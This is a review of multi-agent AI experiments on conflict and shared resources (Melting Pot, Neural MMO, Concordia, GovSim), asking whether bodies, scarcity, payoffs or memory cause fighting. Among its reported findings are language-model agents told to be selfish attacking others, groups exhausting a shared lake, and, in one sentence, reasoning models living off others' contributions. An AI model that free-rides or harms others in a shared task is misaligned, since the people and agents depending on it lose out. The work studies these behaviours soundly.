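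Scheutz, in *Cross-level Interactions Between Conflict Resolution and Survival Games*, separated an agent's strategy in a fight from how it moves around the world. Each round of a fight uses 50 units of energy, leaving uses 350, and the last agent to stay gets a resource that provides 800. After 16 rounds, two agents that never leave have each used as much energy as the resource provides, but they continue until one runs out. When Scheutz put 25 always-fight agents in a world with 25 agents of another kind, none of the always-fight agents survived to the end, whichever kind they faced.

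Scheutz then changed only how the always-fight agents moved. Agents in this world steer by adding up attractions and repulsions from the resources and other agents they can sense. With a mild repulsion from their own kind, some always-fight agents now survived. Doubling that repulsion let them outperform all five kinds of opponent in this test. They still never backed down, but they now fought mostly with opponents that might back down. The opponents kept their original steering, so the experiment does not show that aggression would win if every kind could adjust its movement.

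Scheutz measured survival, not how often agents fought, but the experiment shows that an aggressive strategy's success can depend on which opponents an agent meets. Position and movement let these agents choose their opponents, though a program without a body could do much the same if it could decline some opponents from a list.

### Whether layout is part of a body

The table below shows what the experiments on conflict held fixed and what they varied. All the agents have a position and limited sight, and no study includes agents without these features.

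| Variable | Gathering | Appropriation game | Scheutz's survival game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having a position and limited sight | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Means of attack | Fixed | Varied | Fixed |
| Food supply | Varied | Fixed, except on the unequal map | Fixed |
| Cost of a hit or a round of fighting | Varied | Fixed | Fixed |
| Walls | Fixed | Varied | None |

The walls are better treated as part of the surroundings than as a change in embodiment, even though they limit movement and limited movement is part of having a body. The agents themselves took the same steps, saw equally far and fired the same beam on every map. The walls changed how much an agent's position mattered. They can affect only agents that have a position, so the effect on equality is an effect of layout among such agents.

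A designer could test the effect of position itself by adding a fourth condition to the three matched maps, one in which any agent can reach any apple at any time. If position contributes to inequality mainly by letting agents guard territory, shares should be at least as equal in this condition as on the map without walls. The designer would also need to record hits, and to let agents strike each other from anywhere so that the new condition doesn't remove the means of attack along with position.

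Gathering would need a similar control. Two programs could play without a map, each choosing at every step between claiming an apple and trying to lock the other out. The regrowth time, the removal time and the chance that an attack succeeds would have to match the original game. If scarcity led to as many lockouts in this version as beam attacks in the original, agents would not need positions for scarcity to increase fighting.

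## Melting Pot and Neural MMO

Melting Pot, a suite of several dozen games from DeepMind, includes the orchard game from the 2017 appropriation study. Neural MMO, which began at OpenAI, puts hundreds of agents on one large map with food, water and weapons. Every agent in both suites has a position and a limited view, so results from either suite can't show how agents without those features would behave. Many of the other drivers of conflict vary between games or settings, and a few vary while the others stay fixed.

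### What a Melting Pot score measures

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios. A substrate is the physical part of a test, meaning the map, objects and rules without any players. A scenario puts two groups of players into a substrate. The agents under test are the focal population, and the background population is made up of bots that those agents have never met.

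Researchers can train their agents on the substrate for any length of time and with any method, but they can't train them on the scenarios. The test then places the agents on a familiar map with familiar rules, alongside unfamiliar bots. The agents outnumber the bots in resident scenarios but are outnumbered in visitor scenarios, where they often do best by identifying and following the bots' convention. For example, in a farming game called Allelopathic Harvest, berries ripen faster when everyone plants the same colour, so four visitors that prefer red berries have to join twelve bots in planting green.

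The score is the average reward of the focal agents. To compare games with different rewards, Agapiou and colleagues rescale it so that the worst agent they tried gets 0 and the best gets 1:

score = (reward − worst reward) / (best reward − worst reward)

The worst agent is usually one that acts at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter" trained on the scenario itself. In some scenarios, including one each in Clean Up, the closed version of Commons Harvest and the Inside Out version of Territory, the exploiter did no better than the random agent. Agapiou and colleagues warn that the other agents' scores look artificially high in these scenarios.

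This score does not count attacks, and fighting can raise it. In one Commons Harvest scenario, two greedy bots strip the apple patches, and the recommended response is to hit them with a beam whenever they come close, so an agent would have to be good at fighting to score well there. The score also does not reflect how the focal agents divide their reward. If two of five agents guard the patches and collect 50 apples each while the others get nothing, the average is 20, the same as if each had collected 20.

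Agapiou and colleagues suggest secondary measures that would be more useful for studying conflict. One is the average reward of the background bots, which would fall if the focal agents harmed them. Another is inequality among the bots. A researcher would still have to count hits separately.

Melting Pot is meant to test generalisation to unfamiliar partners, and none of this is a defect for that purpose. It keeps the substrate the same between training and testing so that an agent's difficulties come from the new players and not from an unfamiliar map. A version of each game without bodies would not improve that test, and the lack of this control matters only if the games are used as evidence about embodiment.

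### Commons Harvest and Territory

In Commons Harvest each apple is worth 1 point. As in the appropriation study, an eaten apple grows back only if others remain nearby, but regrowth is slower. The chance of regrowth per step is 2.5% with three or more apples within two squares, 0.5% with two, 0.1% with one and zero with none. Because regrowth differs between the two games, attack rates in one are a poor guide to attack rates in the other.

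The three versions of Commons Harvest differ in how easily players can defend the apples. In the open version, any player can walk up to any patch. The closed version has rooms of apples that a single player can guard, and the partnership version has a room that takes two players to guard. The partnership version partly tests trust, since each guard depends on the other to hold one entrance and leave enough apples for regrowth.

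These versions differ in several ways at once. The closed version adds walls, moves the apples into rooms and lets some players start inside those rooms. If agents fired more in one version than in another, the cause could be the walls, the position of the apples or where the players started.

Comparing scenarios within one version works better. Two scenarios in the open version each put five focal agents with two bots that harvest unsustainably. The bots fire readily in the first scenario but never in the second, where they were trained with a penalty for firing. Because the bots are about equally greedy in both, this pair comes close to isolating the effect of hostile neighbours. The same comparison fails in the closed version because the peaceful bots strip the orchard while the aggressive ones harvest with restraint.

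In Territory, players claim walls by painting them. The paint dries after 25 steps, and the owner then receives a reward from each wall at random, about once every 100 steps. Players can also fire a beam. Two hits remove a player for the rest of the episode, and all of that player's walls become free to claim. In Fearon's terms, this creates a commitment problem, because a removed player can't retaliate. But the beam can also destroy walls permanently, so fighting over them may leave less for the winner.

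In the Rooms version, nine players start in separate rooms, which suggests an obvious way to divide the map. Agapiou and colleagues expect conflict to spread if one player breaks through, because the invader leaves its own room undefended and gives a third player a reason to move in. In the Open version, nine players start close together, at a distance from the walls, and some areas have more walls than others. Inside Out has only five players and generates a new maze for every episode, so they have to settle their borders anew. Layout, starting positions and the distribution of walls all change together across the three versions, and Inside Out also changes the number of players.

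Some Territory scenarios include a bot that does nothing, which leaves more walls for each of the other players. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that this reduced scarcity could increase conflict in Rooms, because whoever takes over the idle bot's land may have too much to defend, which would tempt the other neighbours to attack. The score can't be used to test this, because it measures only how much reward the focal agents received.

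### Clean Up and the matrix games

Clean Up has seven players, an orchard and a river that slowly fills with pollution. Apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and beyond a certain point they stop growing. A player can clean only the water just in front of it, so it has to leave the orchard to clean the river. Everyone is better off if somebody cleans, but each player gains more by staying to eat while others do it.

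Location is part of the cause of this dilemma. If players could clean the river from anywhere, cleaning would take a moment instead of a trip, and they would have less reason to leave it to others. Having a position therefore leads to selfish behavior through its effect on the payoffs. To remove position but keep the payoffs the same, a researcher would have to reduce players' reward each time they cleaned, by as much as they now lose in apples by walking to the river.

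Clean Up also has a beam that removes a player for 50 steps. Players can use it to punish those who never clean or to reduce competition for apples, and a simple count of hits would not distinguish these uses.

Some Melting Pot scenarios differ only in how the bots behave. In one, a single bot joins six focal agents and cleans whenever at least two others are cleaning. In another, the bot waits for three. In a third, the bot cleans for the first 200 steps whatever the others do, then follows the same rule as the first bot. Comparing these scenarios could show how agents respond to a partner that is more or less willing to cooperate when the map and rewards stay the same.

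The "in the Matrix" games place a payoff table from game theory inside a grid. Players walk around collecting tokens that each stand for a strategy. When one player hits another with a beam, the game rewards both according to the tokens they hold, then removes both for a while and resets their tokens. A player's reward is vᵀAw, where v is that player's mix of tokens, w is the other player's mix and A is the payoff table.

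For example, the Chicken version has tokens for "dove" and "hawk". Two doves earn 3 each and two hawks earn nothing. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk earns 5 and the dove earns 2. Every player begins with one token of each kind. Suppose that one player picks up two more hawk tokens, so that its mix is 25% dove and 75% hawk, and the other picks up two more dove tokens. The first player earns

0.25 × (0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 2) + 0.75 × (0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 0) = 3.5

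and the second earns 2. These payoffs are in the same order as those of the snowdrift game, where lattice models found that dealing only with neighbours usually reduces cooperation.

The beam in these games starts an exchange that can benefit both sides, so counting its use as aggression would make two doves look violent if they met often. A better measure of conflict in Chicken is the share of hawk tokens that players bring to their encounters.

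Because the payoff table is separate from the map, a researcher can replace Chicken with the prisoner's dilemma without changing anything else. Changing the number of players also changes other conditions. The Arena versions have eight players and remove both parties for 50 steps after an exchange, while most of the Repeated versions have two players and remove them for 5 steps. Players in an Arena can choose their partners but meet each one less often, so a difference in behaviour could come from partner choice, the longer wait or the lower chance of retaliation.

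Players can't see what tokens the others hold, but they can watch what the others pick up. Because sight is limited, a player has a good idea of a rival's strategy only if it keeps that rival in view. Position and sight therefore determine how much private information there is, and private information was Fearon's first explanation for why fights happen.

The table summarises the four families as Agapiou and colleagues present them.

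| Variable | Commons Harvest | Territory | Clean Up | In the Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed within each game |
| Spatial contact | Bundled with layout | Bundled with layout and number of players | Fixed | Bundled with number of players and removal time |
| Scarcity | Same regrowth rule, but bundled with layout | Bundled with layout and number of players | Same growth rule; supply depends on cleaning | Tokens carry no reward of their own |
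| Payoffs | Varied, by sharing rewards | Varied, by sharing rewards | Varied, by sharing rewards | Varied, by sharing rewards or changing the table |
| Memory | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Beam | Same rule; bots' use of it varies | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed apart from removal time; starts an exchange |

Memory is a property of the agents here, and all the learning agents in the benchmark runs had the same amount. Payoffs count as varied because Agapiou and colleagues trained some agents on their own reward and others on the average reward of the group. Agents trained on the group average did worse overall, but they were the only ones to do significantly better than random agents in Clean Up, and they scored best in the open and partnership versions of Commons Harvest. The bodies and maps were the same under both kinds of reward, so the difference comes from the payoffs. Because it is a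 difference in score, and each method had only three training runs, it is only rough evidence about how often agents would attack.

### Language-model agents in Commons Harvest

In *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) put three language-model agents into a version of Commons Harvest with six apple trees. Their software described the visible part of the map in words and coordinates, and each agent replied with an action such as exploring, going to a position or immobilising a named player. GPT-4 chose the actions, while the older GPT-3.5 did most of the planning and reflecting. The agents had a long-term memory of past events. They also had information about how apples regrow, including that a tree dies once it is bare.

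Mosquera and colleagues ran five versions of this game, ten times each, for up to about 100 rounds. In three versions, they told the agents to be cooperative, told them to be selfish or gave them no personality. The other two repeated the cooperative and selfish instructions and added a description of what that behaviour would look like in this game. The map, the apples and the agents' sight stayed the same, so the experiment varied instructions as a possible cause of conflict.

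Agents with no personality collected the most apples per head. Selfish agents came next, and cooperative agents collected the fewest and attacked least. Mosquera and colleagues conclude that the models equated cooperation with not attacking, even when an attack might be the only way to stop someone from ruining a tree. Agents in all five versions were about equally likely to approach a tree's last apple, so the cooperative ones were apparently no more careful with the trees. A hit removed its victim for five steps, which may have given the trees some time to recover, much as in the appropriation study.

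The selfish instruction had a less predictable effect. Agents told to be selfish attacked often, but when they also had a description of selfish behaviour, they attacked much less and spent more time exploring. The researchers could not explain why.

Mosquera and colleagues then made the game harder by leaving only one tree. They repeated the runs with cooperative agents, selfish agents and agents without a personality. No group harvested sustainably. The cooperative agents picked apples a little more slowly and kept the tree alive slightly longer, but they did not earn a better reward than the others.

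It is tempting to treat this as a test of scarcity. But the single tree stood in a confined space where the agents could see it constantly, so several things changed at once:

| | Six trees | One tree |
|---|---|---|
| Food supply | Larger | Much smaller |
| Space | Full map | Confined |
| View of the food | Agents have to look for it | Always in sight |
| Contact between agents | Agents can spread out | All three gather around one tree |
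| Average running time | About 120 to 151 minutes | About 14 to 16 minutes |

The runs were probably shorter because of the other changes, since a run ended when no apples were left. Agents reflected on their experience about once every three rounds, so in a short run they had less time to learn who was greedy or who had attacked them. The single-tree condition therefore probably changed how much useful memory they had.

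Cooperative agents did clearly worse than the others with six trees and about as well with one. The effect of the instruction seems to depend on the surroundings, but the experiment can't show which part of them is responsible. Scarce food may make restraint more valuable, crowding may make attacks easier for everyone, or constant sight of the tree may remove the advantage of agents that explore. Mosquera and colleagues report rewards and remaining apples, but not attacks, for the single-tree runs, so it isn't clear whether the agents fought more.

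If food supply, space and sight each have two settings, there are eight possible combinations, and Mosquera and colleagues ran two of them. One tree on the full map would have changed only the food supply. Six trees in a small space would have shown the effect of crowding when there was plenty to eat. A single-tree run cost about 80 cents, compared with $7 to $9 for the matching runs with six trees, so at least some of the missing combinations would have been affordable. But Mosquera and colleagues wanted to find out whether the agents could cope with harder situations, so it made sense to change everything together.

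In another condition, two language-model agents shared a game with two of Melting Pot's aggressive bots. The bots attacked almost five times as often, but the agents' attacks were more than twice as likely to hit. Better judgement could explain the agents' accuracy, and Mosquera and colleagues do describe their behaviour as more coherent. The controls could also explain it, because the agents named a player to immobilise and the software handled the individual movements, whereas the bots had to turn and aim for themselves. The bots also made only one move for every two that an agent made. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the type of agent from the effects of its controls and speed.

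In the last condition, the researchers told all three agents that one of them, Pedro, was entirely selfish and a danger to the trees. They also told Pedro to be selfish. The other two agents directed 86% of their attacks at him, compared with about 50% if they had chosen targets at random. Pedro had the same kind of body as the others, so embodiment does not explain why they attacked him most. The effects of the warning and of his behaviour are harder to separate, because the agent they were warned about was also the one told to be selfish. Warning the others about Pedro without telling him to be selfish would have shown how much the accusation mattered by itself.

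GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old by 2026, so these attack rates may not be typical of current models, but the bundled conditions would be a problem with any model.

### Food, water and weapons in Neural MMO

Neural MMO's rules are based on massively multiplayer online games, in which large numbers of people explore, trade and fight in one persistent world. In the first version (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019), agents start at the edge of a map and see a 15-by-15-tile square around them. At each step, they can move one tile and make one attack. Their only reward is 1 point for every step they stay alive.

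An agent starts with 32 units each of food and water and uses one of each per step. A forest tile provides 5 units of food and then stays bare for 40 steps on average. Water tiles never run out, but agents have to be next to one to drink. An agent that has run out of food loses 1 of its 10 health points per step, and it loses another if it has also run out of water. An agent that neither ate nor drank would last about 37 steps.

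Agents have three ways to attack. A melee attack does 10 points of damage to a neighbour, enough to kill a healthy agent in one hit. A ranged attack does 2 points from up to two tiles away. A mage attack does 1 point from up to three tiles away and freezes the target for two steps, which gives the attacker time to escape or move closer.

Each point of damage also transfers a unit of food and a unit of water from the victim to the attacker, so a successful melee attack can provide as much food as two forest tiles, plus water. Suarez and colleagues added this rule to give agents a reason to fight. They also deliberately made melee attacks so powerful that the first to strike wins, to check whether agents would learn to keep their distance. An agent with a body in this world therefore also has hunger, a reward for violence and a first-strike advantage. If agents fight, any of the three could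 be the reason.

### Larger populations and separate territories

In their first comparison, Suarez and colleagues trained agents in worlds that held up to 16, 32, 64 or 128 agents, divided into one, two, four or eight "species" respectively, each with its own neural network. They then put the groups together in one world, where agents from the larger settings consistently lived longer. Because the number of agents and the number of species rose together, we can't tell from this result which one helped.

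Suarez and colleagues then varied the number of agents and the number of species separately on a fixed map. With more agents, the population explored more of the map. Adding species led each one to keep to its own area, an effect they call niche formation. The species specialised mainly by living in different places, not by taking up different trades. *Neural MMO v1.3*, a short paper from 2020, repeats both findings and adds that they come from an earlier version of the world with the same core game.

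The agents were apparently spreading out to avoid each other. After a few minutes of training, they already predicted a shorter life for themselves when another agent was near. This bears on the expectation that having a body makes agents rivals, because a body that can move also lets an agent keep away from a rival. But Suarez and colleagues note that clear patterns of this kind appear only where meeting others is a disadvantage, and they set up their experiment so that it was. The effect of population size was also much harder to see when the map changed from one run to the next, because agents in small populations then explored well too.

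The platform's later version produced a similar result with combat turned off. In *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2021) trained agents in populations of up to 4, 32 or 256. Agents in the smallest populations stayed near their starting place and lived on what grew there, while those in larger populations learned to forage across the whole map. When the researchers put a larger number of agents trained in small populations into one world, overcrowding and starvation followed.

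Like the *Survivor* game, these population experiments do not separate scarcity from crowding. Increasing the number of forest tiles in proportion to the number of agents would keep food per agent the same and leave crowding as the main difference.

### What users can switch off

The 2021 version divides its rules into four systems: resources, combat, skill progression, and a combined system for equipment and characters that follow a script. According to Suarez and colleagues, users choose which systems to turn on in a simple configuration file. Two of them, resources and combat, would make a useful factorial design:

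| | Combat off | Combat on |
|---|---|---|
| Resources off | No hunger and no means of attack | Attacks without hunger |
| Resources on | Competition for food without attacks | Hunger and attacks together |

The condition with combat but no resources best tests the claim that a body's needs lead to violence. Agents there can hurt each other but never need to eat. If they attacked as often as hungry agents did, hunger would not be the main cause. But attacking may itself be a way to get food, as it was in the 2019 version of Neural MMO. Turning off resources would then remove a reward for fighting as well as a need.

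Users can also adjust individual parameters. Setting the rates at which agents lose food and water to zero would remove only the need to eat and drink, leaving the forests, the weapons and the agents' health in place. This would be close to giving an agent a body that never gets hungry.

Neural MMO has no similar setting for turning off position. In every configuration, each agent occupies a tile and observes the tiles around it. Users can extend the range of an attack, but agents can target only those they can see, so a longer range would not let every agent attack every other. Researchers can therefore use Neural MMO to separate hunger and weapons from the rest of a body, but not to test what having a location contributes to conflict.

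The published experiments don't complete the table. Suarez and colleagues ran one with resources and progression, one with resources and combat, and several with all four systems. The run with resources and combat also had teams of four, and its agents learned nothing significant until the researchers stopped teammates from hurting each other and added a reward for attacking other agents. Fighting in that run is therefore unsurprising, and the run can't be compared directly with the peaceful one, which had resources and progression.

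Two of their scripted programs come closer to a controlled comparison. Both search for food and water in the same way, but one also attacks agents that look weaker and flees from stronger ones. On small maps, where each program played among copies of itself, the peaceful agents lived for 252 steps on average and the fighting ones for 77. On large maps the figures were 3,224 and 426. The world and the bodies were the same, so the difference comes from the added rules for fighting and fleeing. The comparison shows how much fighting shortens survival across the group, but not why agents would start fighting, since the researchers wrote the attacks into the program.

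Agents trained with all game systems on and penalized only for dying first learned to find food, then to fight each other, and finally to attack harmless scripted characters that dropped equipment. Their average lifetime rose at first, then fell once they learned to fight. Suarez and colleagues attribute this sequence to competition. The result is some of the best evidence in either suite that agents with bodies and needs can learn to attack without being directly rewarded for it. However, hunger, crowding, equipment and the gains from combat experience were all present from the start, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

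Like the designers of Melting Pot, the Neural MMO team had other aims. They wanted a world rich enough for large populations to learn complex skills. In 2019, Suarez and colleagues considered the objection that they were cherry-picking their environment, and replied that this was the objective, because complex behaviour depends on good game design. A world built on that principle will contain many causes of conflict at once.

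In *Neural MMO 2.0*, Suárez, Isola and colleagues (2023) replaced the general goal of survival with tasks that users can set for each agent or team, and challenged researchers to train agents that could handle new tasks, maps and opponents. They thought survival had been too broad a goal. Even the best entries in an earlier competition had not learned to use all the game's systems, probably because a few dominant strategies were enough to stay alive.

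A researcher can vary the payoffs alone by changing the agents' tasks. In the standard setting, 128 agents share a world, and they could have the same hunger, sight and weapons whether their task was to travel a certain distance or to kill. Suárez and colleagues give a killing task as one of their programming examples. Each kill adds 6% to an agent's progress, with a bonus of 10% for the first and 30% for the third, so ten kills complete the task. An agent with this task has a reason to attack its neighbours even when it has plenty to eat.

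## Concordia and GovSim: simulations run in text

In Neural MMO, an agent cannot make a melee attack on a target two tiles away, because the program checks the distance. Agents in Concordia and GovSim act by writing words or giving numbers, and no map limits what they can do. A Concordia designer can describe bodies in any detail, but a language model's output often determines whether those details affect what happens. GovSim agents have no bodies, and many groups of them use up the resource they share, so GovSim can test whether that failure requires a body.

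### One turn in Concordia

*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concordia, a Google software library for building simulations with language-model agents. Concordia borrows from tabletop games such as Dungeons & Dragons, where players say what their characters attempt and a game master says what happens. In Concordia, the game master is a program that usually relies on a language model.

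As an invented example, suppose that Alice and Bob sell beans at a market, and Alice wants Bob's last bag. Her turn would go as follows:

1. The game master updates its account of the world and sends Alice the part she should know, such as where she is.
2. Alice's long-term memory, a collection of sentences, stores this observation. Her components, which are modules that each cover one subject such as her identity or her plan, search the memory and produce short statements.
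3. The software joins these statements into a prompt and asks a language model what Alice does next. The answer is that she snatches the bag.
4. The game master combines Alice's attempt with statements from its own components, such as who is where and who owns what. A language model then reasons its way to an event statement, perhaps that Alice grabs the bag but Bob holds on to the strap.
5. The game master's components update themselves from that sentence. Bob receives an observation if the game master judges that he noticed.
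6. The game master checks whether the episode should end. If not, the next player acts.

Players act in random order within each step, so chance decides whether Alice gets to grab the bag before Bob can hide it.

### What the code tracks

Vezhnevets and colleagues use the term "grounded variables" for facts that the game master has to track and check. The experimenter chooses them for each simulation. For example, a Python component can record how much money an agent has and reject any payment larger than that. Much of the rest of the simulated world is described only in text.

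| Fact | How Concordia keeps it |
|---|---|
| Money, possessions, votes | As variables that ordinary code can update and check |
| Location | As a statement from a component, such as that Alice is at the pub; a designer can add code to check it |
| Hunger and health | In optional components; code can count calories, for example |
| Distance, strength, wounds | Only in the narration, unless the designer adds a variable |
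| Who noticed an event | By the game master's judgement each time |

In the market example, an inventory component would record the theft if the game master allowed it. But no code determines how close Alice has to stand, whether she is stronger than Bob, or whether he gets hurt. Changing the language model, or making a small change to the scenario text, might let her escape with the beans. Contact, injury and any scarcity that the code doesn't track therefore depend on the text and on the model that interprets it.

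In Concordia, a designer can describe an agent's hunger without enforcing its effects. A hunger component adds a statement to the agent's prompt that it is hungry. This may lead the model to make the agent steal food, but the agent can go without eating forever unless the game master has a rule for starvation. Without that rule, hunger works more like a role instruction than like the food meter in Neural MMO.

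A later Concordia paper, *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (2025), presents this flexibility as an advantage. The game master improvises the open-ended details, and the designer codes only the mechanics that matter to the research question. This is reasonable for a study of gossip or elections. In a study of embodiment, the body is the mechanic that matters, and if the game master improvises it, agents could have different bodies in two runs of the same world.

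A designer can prevent this by adding a health variable, a fixed amount of damage per blow and a rule that agents can strike only others in the same place. Unlike in Neural MMO, the designer can also remove position, because location is a separate component and the same code can still track money and goods without it.

### Swapping memory, models and roles

Designers can also change an agent's components without changing the game master. In one of Concordia's example simulations, four friends are snowed in at a pub, and two of them are arguing over a crashed car. Their components answer three questions: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person the agent is, and what such a person does in such a situation. Agents in another example, a day in the town of Riverbend, have components for reflection, planning and identity. Putting the Riverbend agents in the pub would show whether a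 different way of thinking changes the quarrel.

Memory is harder to remove without changing anything else. Concordia creates an agent's past by writing a backstory and turning it into memories from different ages. Erasing Alice's memory would remove her grudge against Bob, but also much of her personality. A cleaner ablation would keep the backstory and block only memories of events during the simulation. The designer would also have to check the observations the game master gives Alice, because it has its own memory and could remind her of what happened.

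If the agents and the game master use the same language model, replacing it changes both how often agents attempt violence and how often they succeed. To separate these effects, the designer should keep the game master's model fixed while changing the agents' model, then do the reverse.

Vezhnevets and colleagues stress that a Concordia agent has no built-in reward to maximise. The language model continues a text about a certain kind of person, so if Alice's backstory makes her a thief, she may steal beans even if she has no use for them. This limits how far Fearon's model applies, because the model assumes that each side tries to get as much as it can.

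### The 2024 contest

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report the results of a contest held at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. The 25 teams that submitted agents all had to use Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. They could change only the software around it, such as how it used memory or calculated payoffs. The contest had five substrates, which here means the rules of a social situation and not a map:

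- In Haggling, two to four merchants bargain over the price of fruit.
- In Labor Collective Action, workers choose between striking for higher wages and continuing to earn.
- In State Formation, the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- In Reality Show, contestants talk between rounds of games such as the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken.
- In Pub Coordination, friends with different favourites try to choose the same pub, and some pubs close unexpectedly.

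The final evaluation used 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen. As in Melting Pot, the agents under test were sometimes the majority and sometimes the minority. A language model scored the outcomes, and Smith and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the lowest possible score in each scenario became 0 and the highest became 1. The average rescaled score was 0.426. Only five agents did clearly better than a baseline called the "rational agent". Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following a convention or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

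An agent's success also depended on its partners. The agent that ranked first in the main evaluation came last when the top six played each other, and the eventual winner had ranked fourth. The winner looked for common ground with the other agents while tracking its own expected profit.

Smith and colleagues caution that the low scores may partly reflect overfitting, since several teams reported much better results on the practice scenarios. The model also sometimes produced text unrelated to the task. Every team used the same model, so differences between language models can't explain the differences in score. But each team's software differed from the others in many ways at once, so the ranking can't show how much memory or any other single component contributed.

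The contest does not test embodiment. Its characters have bodies in the stories, and raiders threaten some of them, but the score measures whether agents achieve gains from cooperation, not attacks or injuries. The scenarios differ in time, place, partners and number of players, and Smith and colleagues describe no pair that differs only in physical presence.

Such a pair of scenarios would not be hard to write. Two merchants could bargain across a stall in one version and by letter in the other, with the same coins, fruit and deadlines. The merchants at the stall could also snatch the fruit, so those writing letters would need an equally effective way to cheat, such as keeping a payment without sending the fruit.

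### A shared lake

GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, relies much less on narration. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gave five language-model agents a shared resource whose size the program calculates. In the fishery version, the resource is a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses a catch, and the program removes all the catches at once. The agents then learn what everyone caught and can discuss it. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses permanently.

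If each agent takes 10 tons from a full lake, 50 tons remain and double to 100, so the group can do the same every month. If each takes 12, 40 remain and double to 80. If each takes 12 again, 20 remain and double to 40. In the third month the agents want 60 tons, but only 40 exist. The program hands these out at random, which empties the lake.

An agent can gain by taking slightly more than its share. If one agent takes 15 tons and the others take 10 each, the lake has 90 tons the next month. To let it refill, the group must catch 40 tons instead of 50, which is 2 tons less each if they share the cut equally. Over the two months, the greedy agent gains 3 tons and each of the others loses 2, so this is a social dilemma.

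Emptying the lake, however, is a poor choice even for a selfish agent. If the others take 10 tons each, an agent can take at most 60 in the first month, which leaves nothing for later months. Taking 10 tons a month for a year would give it 120. The instructions tell each agent to optimise its income over many months, so an agent that empties the lake at once fails at the goal it was given.

### Which models kept the resource alive

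A run lasts up to 12 months. Survival time is the number of months before the resource collapses, and the survival rate is the share of runs that reach month 12. Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times: five in the fishery, five in a pasture version and five in a polluted river version, all with the same arithmetic.

| Model | Survival rate | Average survival time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 |
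| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 |
| Eight other models | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 |

Poor reasoning seems to explain many of these failures better than greed does. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch with no group to compete against, even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also sustained the resource longer (R² = 0.92). This is a correlation across models, though, and a model that calculates well may also negotiate better.

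To test the effect of communication, Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions for the four models with survival rates above 10%. Overuse of the resource rose by 22%, or 21% according to another passage in their paper. This ablation supports a causal claim because the resource, the payoffs and the models stayed the same. It does not show how communication affects the weaker models, which usually emptied the lake in the first month, before they had a chance to talk.

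Another change is harder to interpret. Adding one sentence to the agents' memory, about what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount, increased average survival time by four months. Piatti and colleagues wanted the agents to consider what would happen if everybody did the same, which is a form of moral reasoning. But the sentence also includes the largest sustainable catch, so the number alone may have helped the agents.

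In the second change, a newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. The newcomer also did not know what the group had done before, so its selfish instructions, its ignorance of the group's history, or both could have caused the drop. Testing an equally ignorant newcomer with ordinary instructions would have helped to separate the two effects.

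### Results with newer models

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery simulation with some of the original models and several others, usually with only three runs each. GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 lasted all 12 months every time. GPT-4o's earlier score of 53.3% is consistent with this, because it also covered the pasture and the river, where models did worse.

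With GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, the fish stock collapsed in the first month. Each of the five agents took exactly 20 tons, a fifth of the stock. They seem to have divided the fish fairly and forgotten that the stock had to grow back, rather than fought over it. When Curvo and colleagues recast the problem as clearing rubbish from a shared house, with equivalent arithmetic, GPT-4o-mini and most of the other models that had failed passed.

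Curvo and colleagues also mixed GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 agents in groups of five. With one GPT-4o-mini agent and four DeepSeek-V3 agents, the GPT-4o-mini agent overfished at first but cut its catch after the others proposed a limit, and the lake survived in every run. The lake survived in one of three runs with two GPT-4o-mini agents, and in none with three or four. The rules and group size stayed the same, so the difference comes from the mix of models.

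Later studies can't easily extend the 2024 ranking because they change the game or the score. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-32B, but it varies the relations between agents and uses groups of three as well as five. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes the discussions and defines survival as the percentage of the 12 rounds that the resource lasts. A group whose resource lasts six rounds scores 50% by this definition but counts as a failure in the original survival rate.

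*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reviews related experiments and concludes that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites a 2025 study where agents could pay to punish each other, and reports that models built for reasoning were more likely than others to live off the group's contributions.

Even a perfect score would call for some caution, because a model could do well by recognising the puzzle. Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that language models have read many papers on the prisoner's dilemma, which affects how they play it. An overfished lake is nearly as familiar an example, and recent models may have read about GovSim itself.

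### Depletion without a body

The table shows how the contest and the original GovSim experiments treat the main drivers of conflict.

| Variable | Concordia contest | GovSim |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Described in the text, without a matched pair | Absent |
| Scarcity | Bundled with the scenario | Same starting stock and growth rule |
| Payoffs | Bundled with the scenario | Fixed |
| Memory | Bundled with the rest of each team's software | Fixed, apart from the added sentence and the newcomer |
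| Communication | Bundled with the scenario | Varied |
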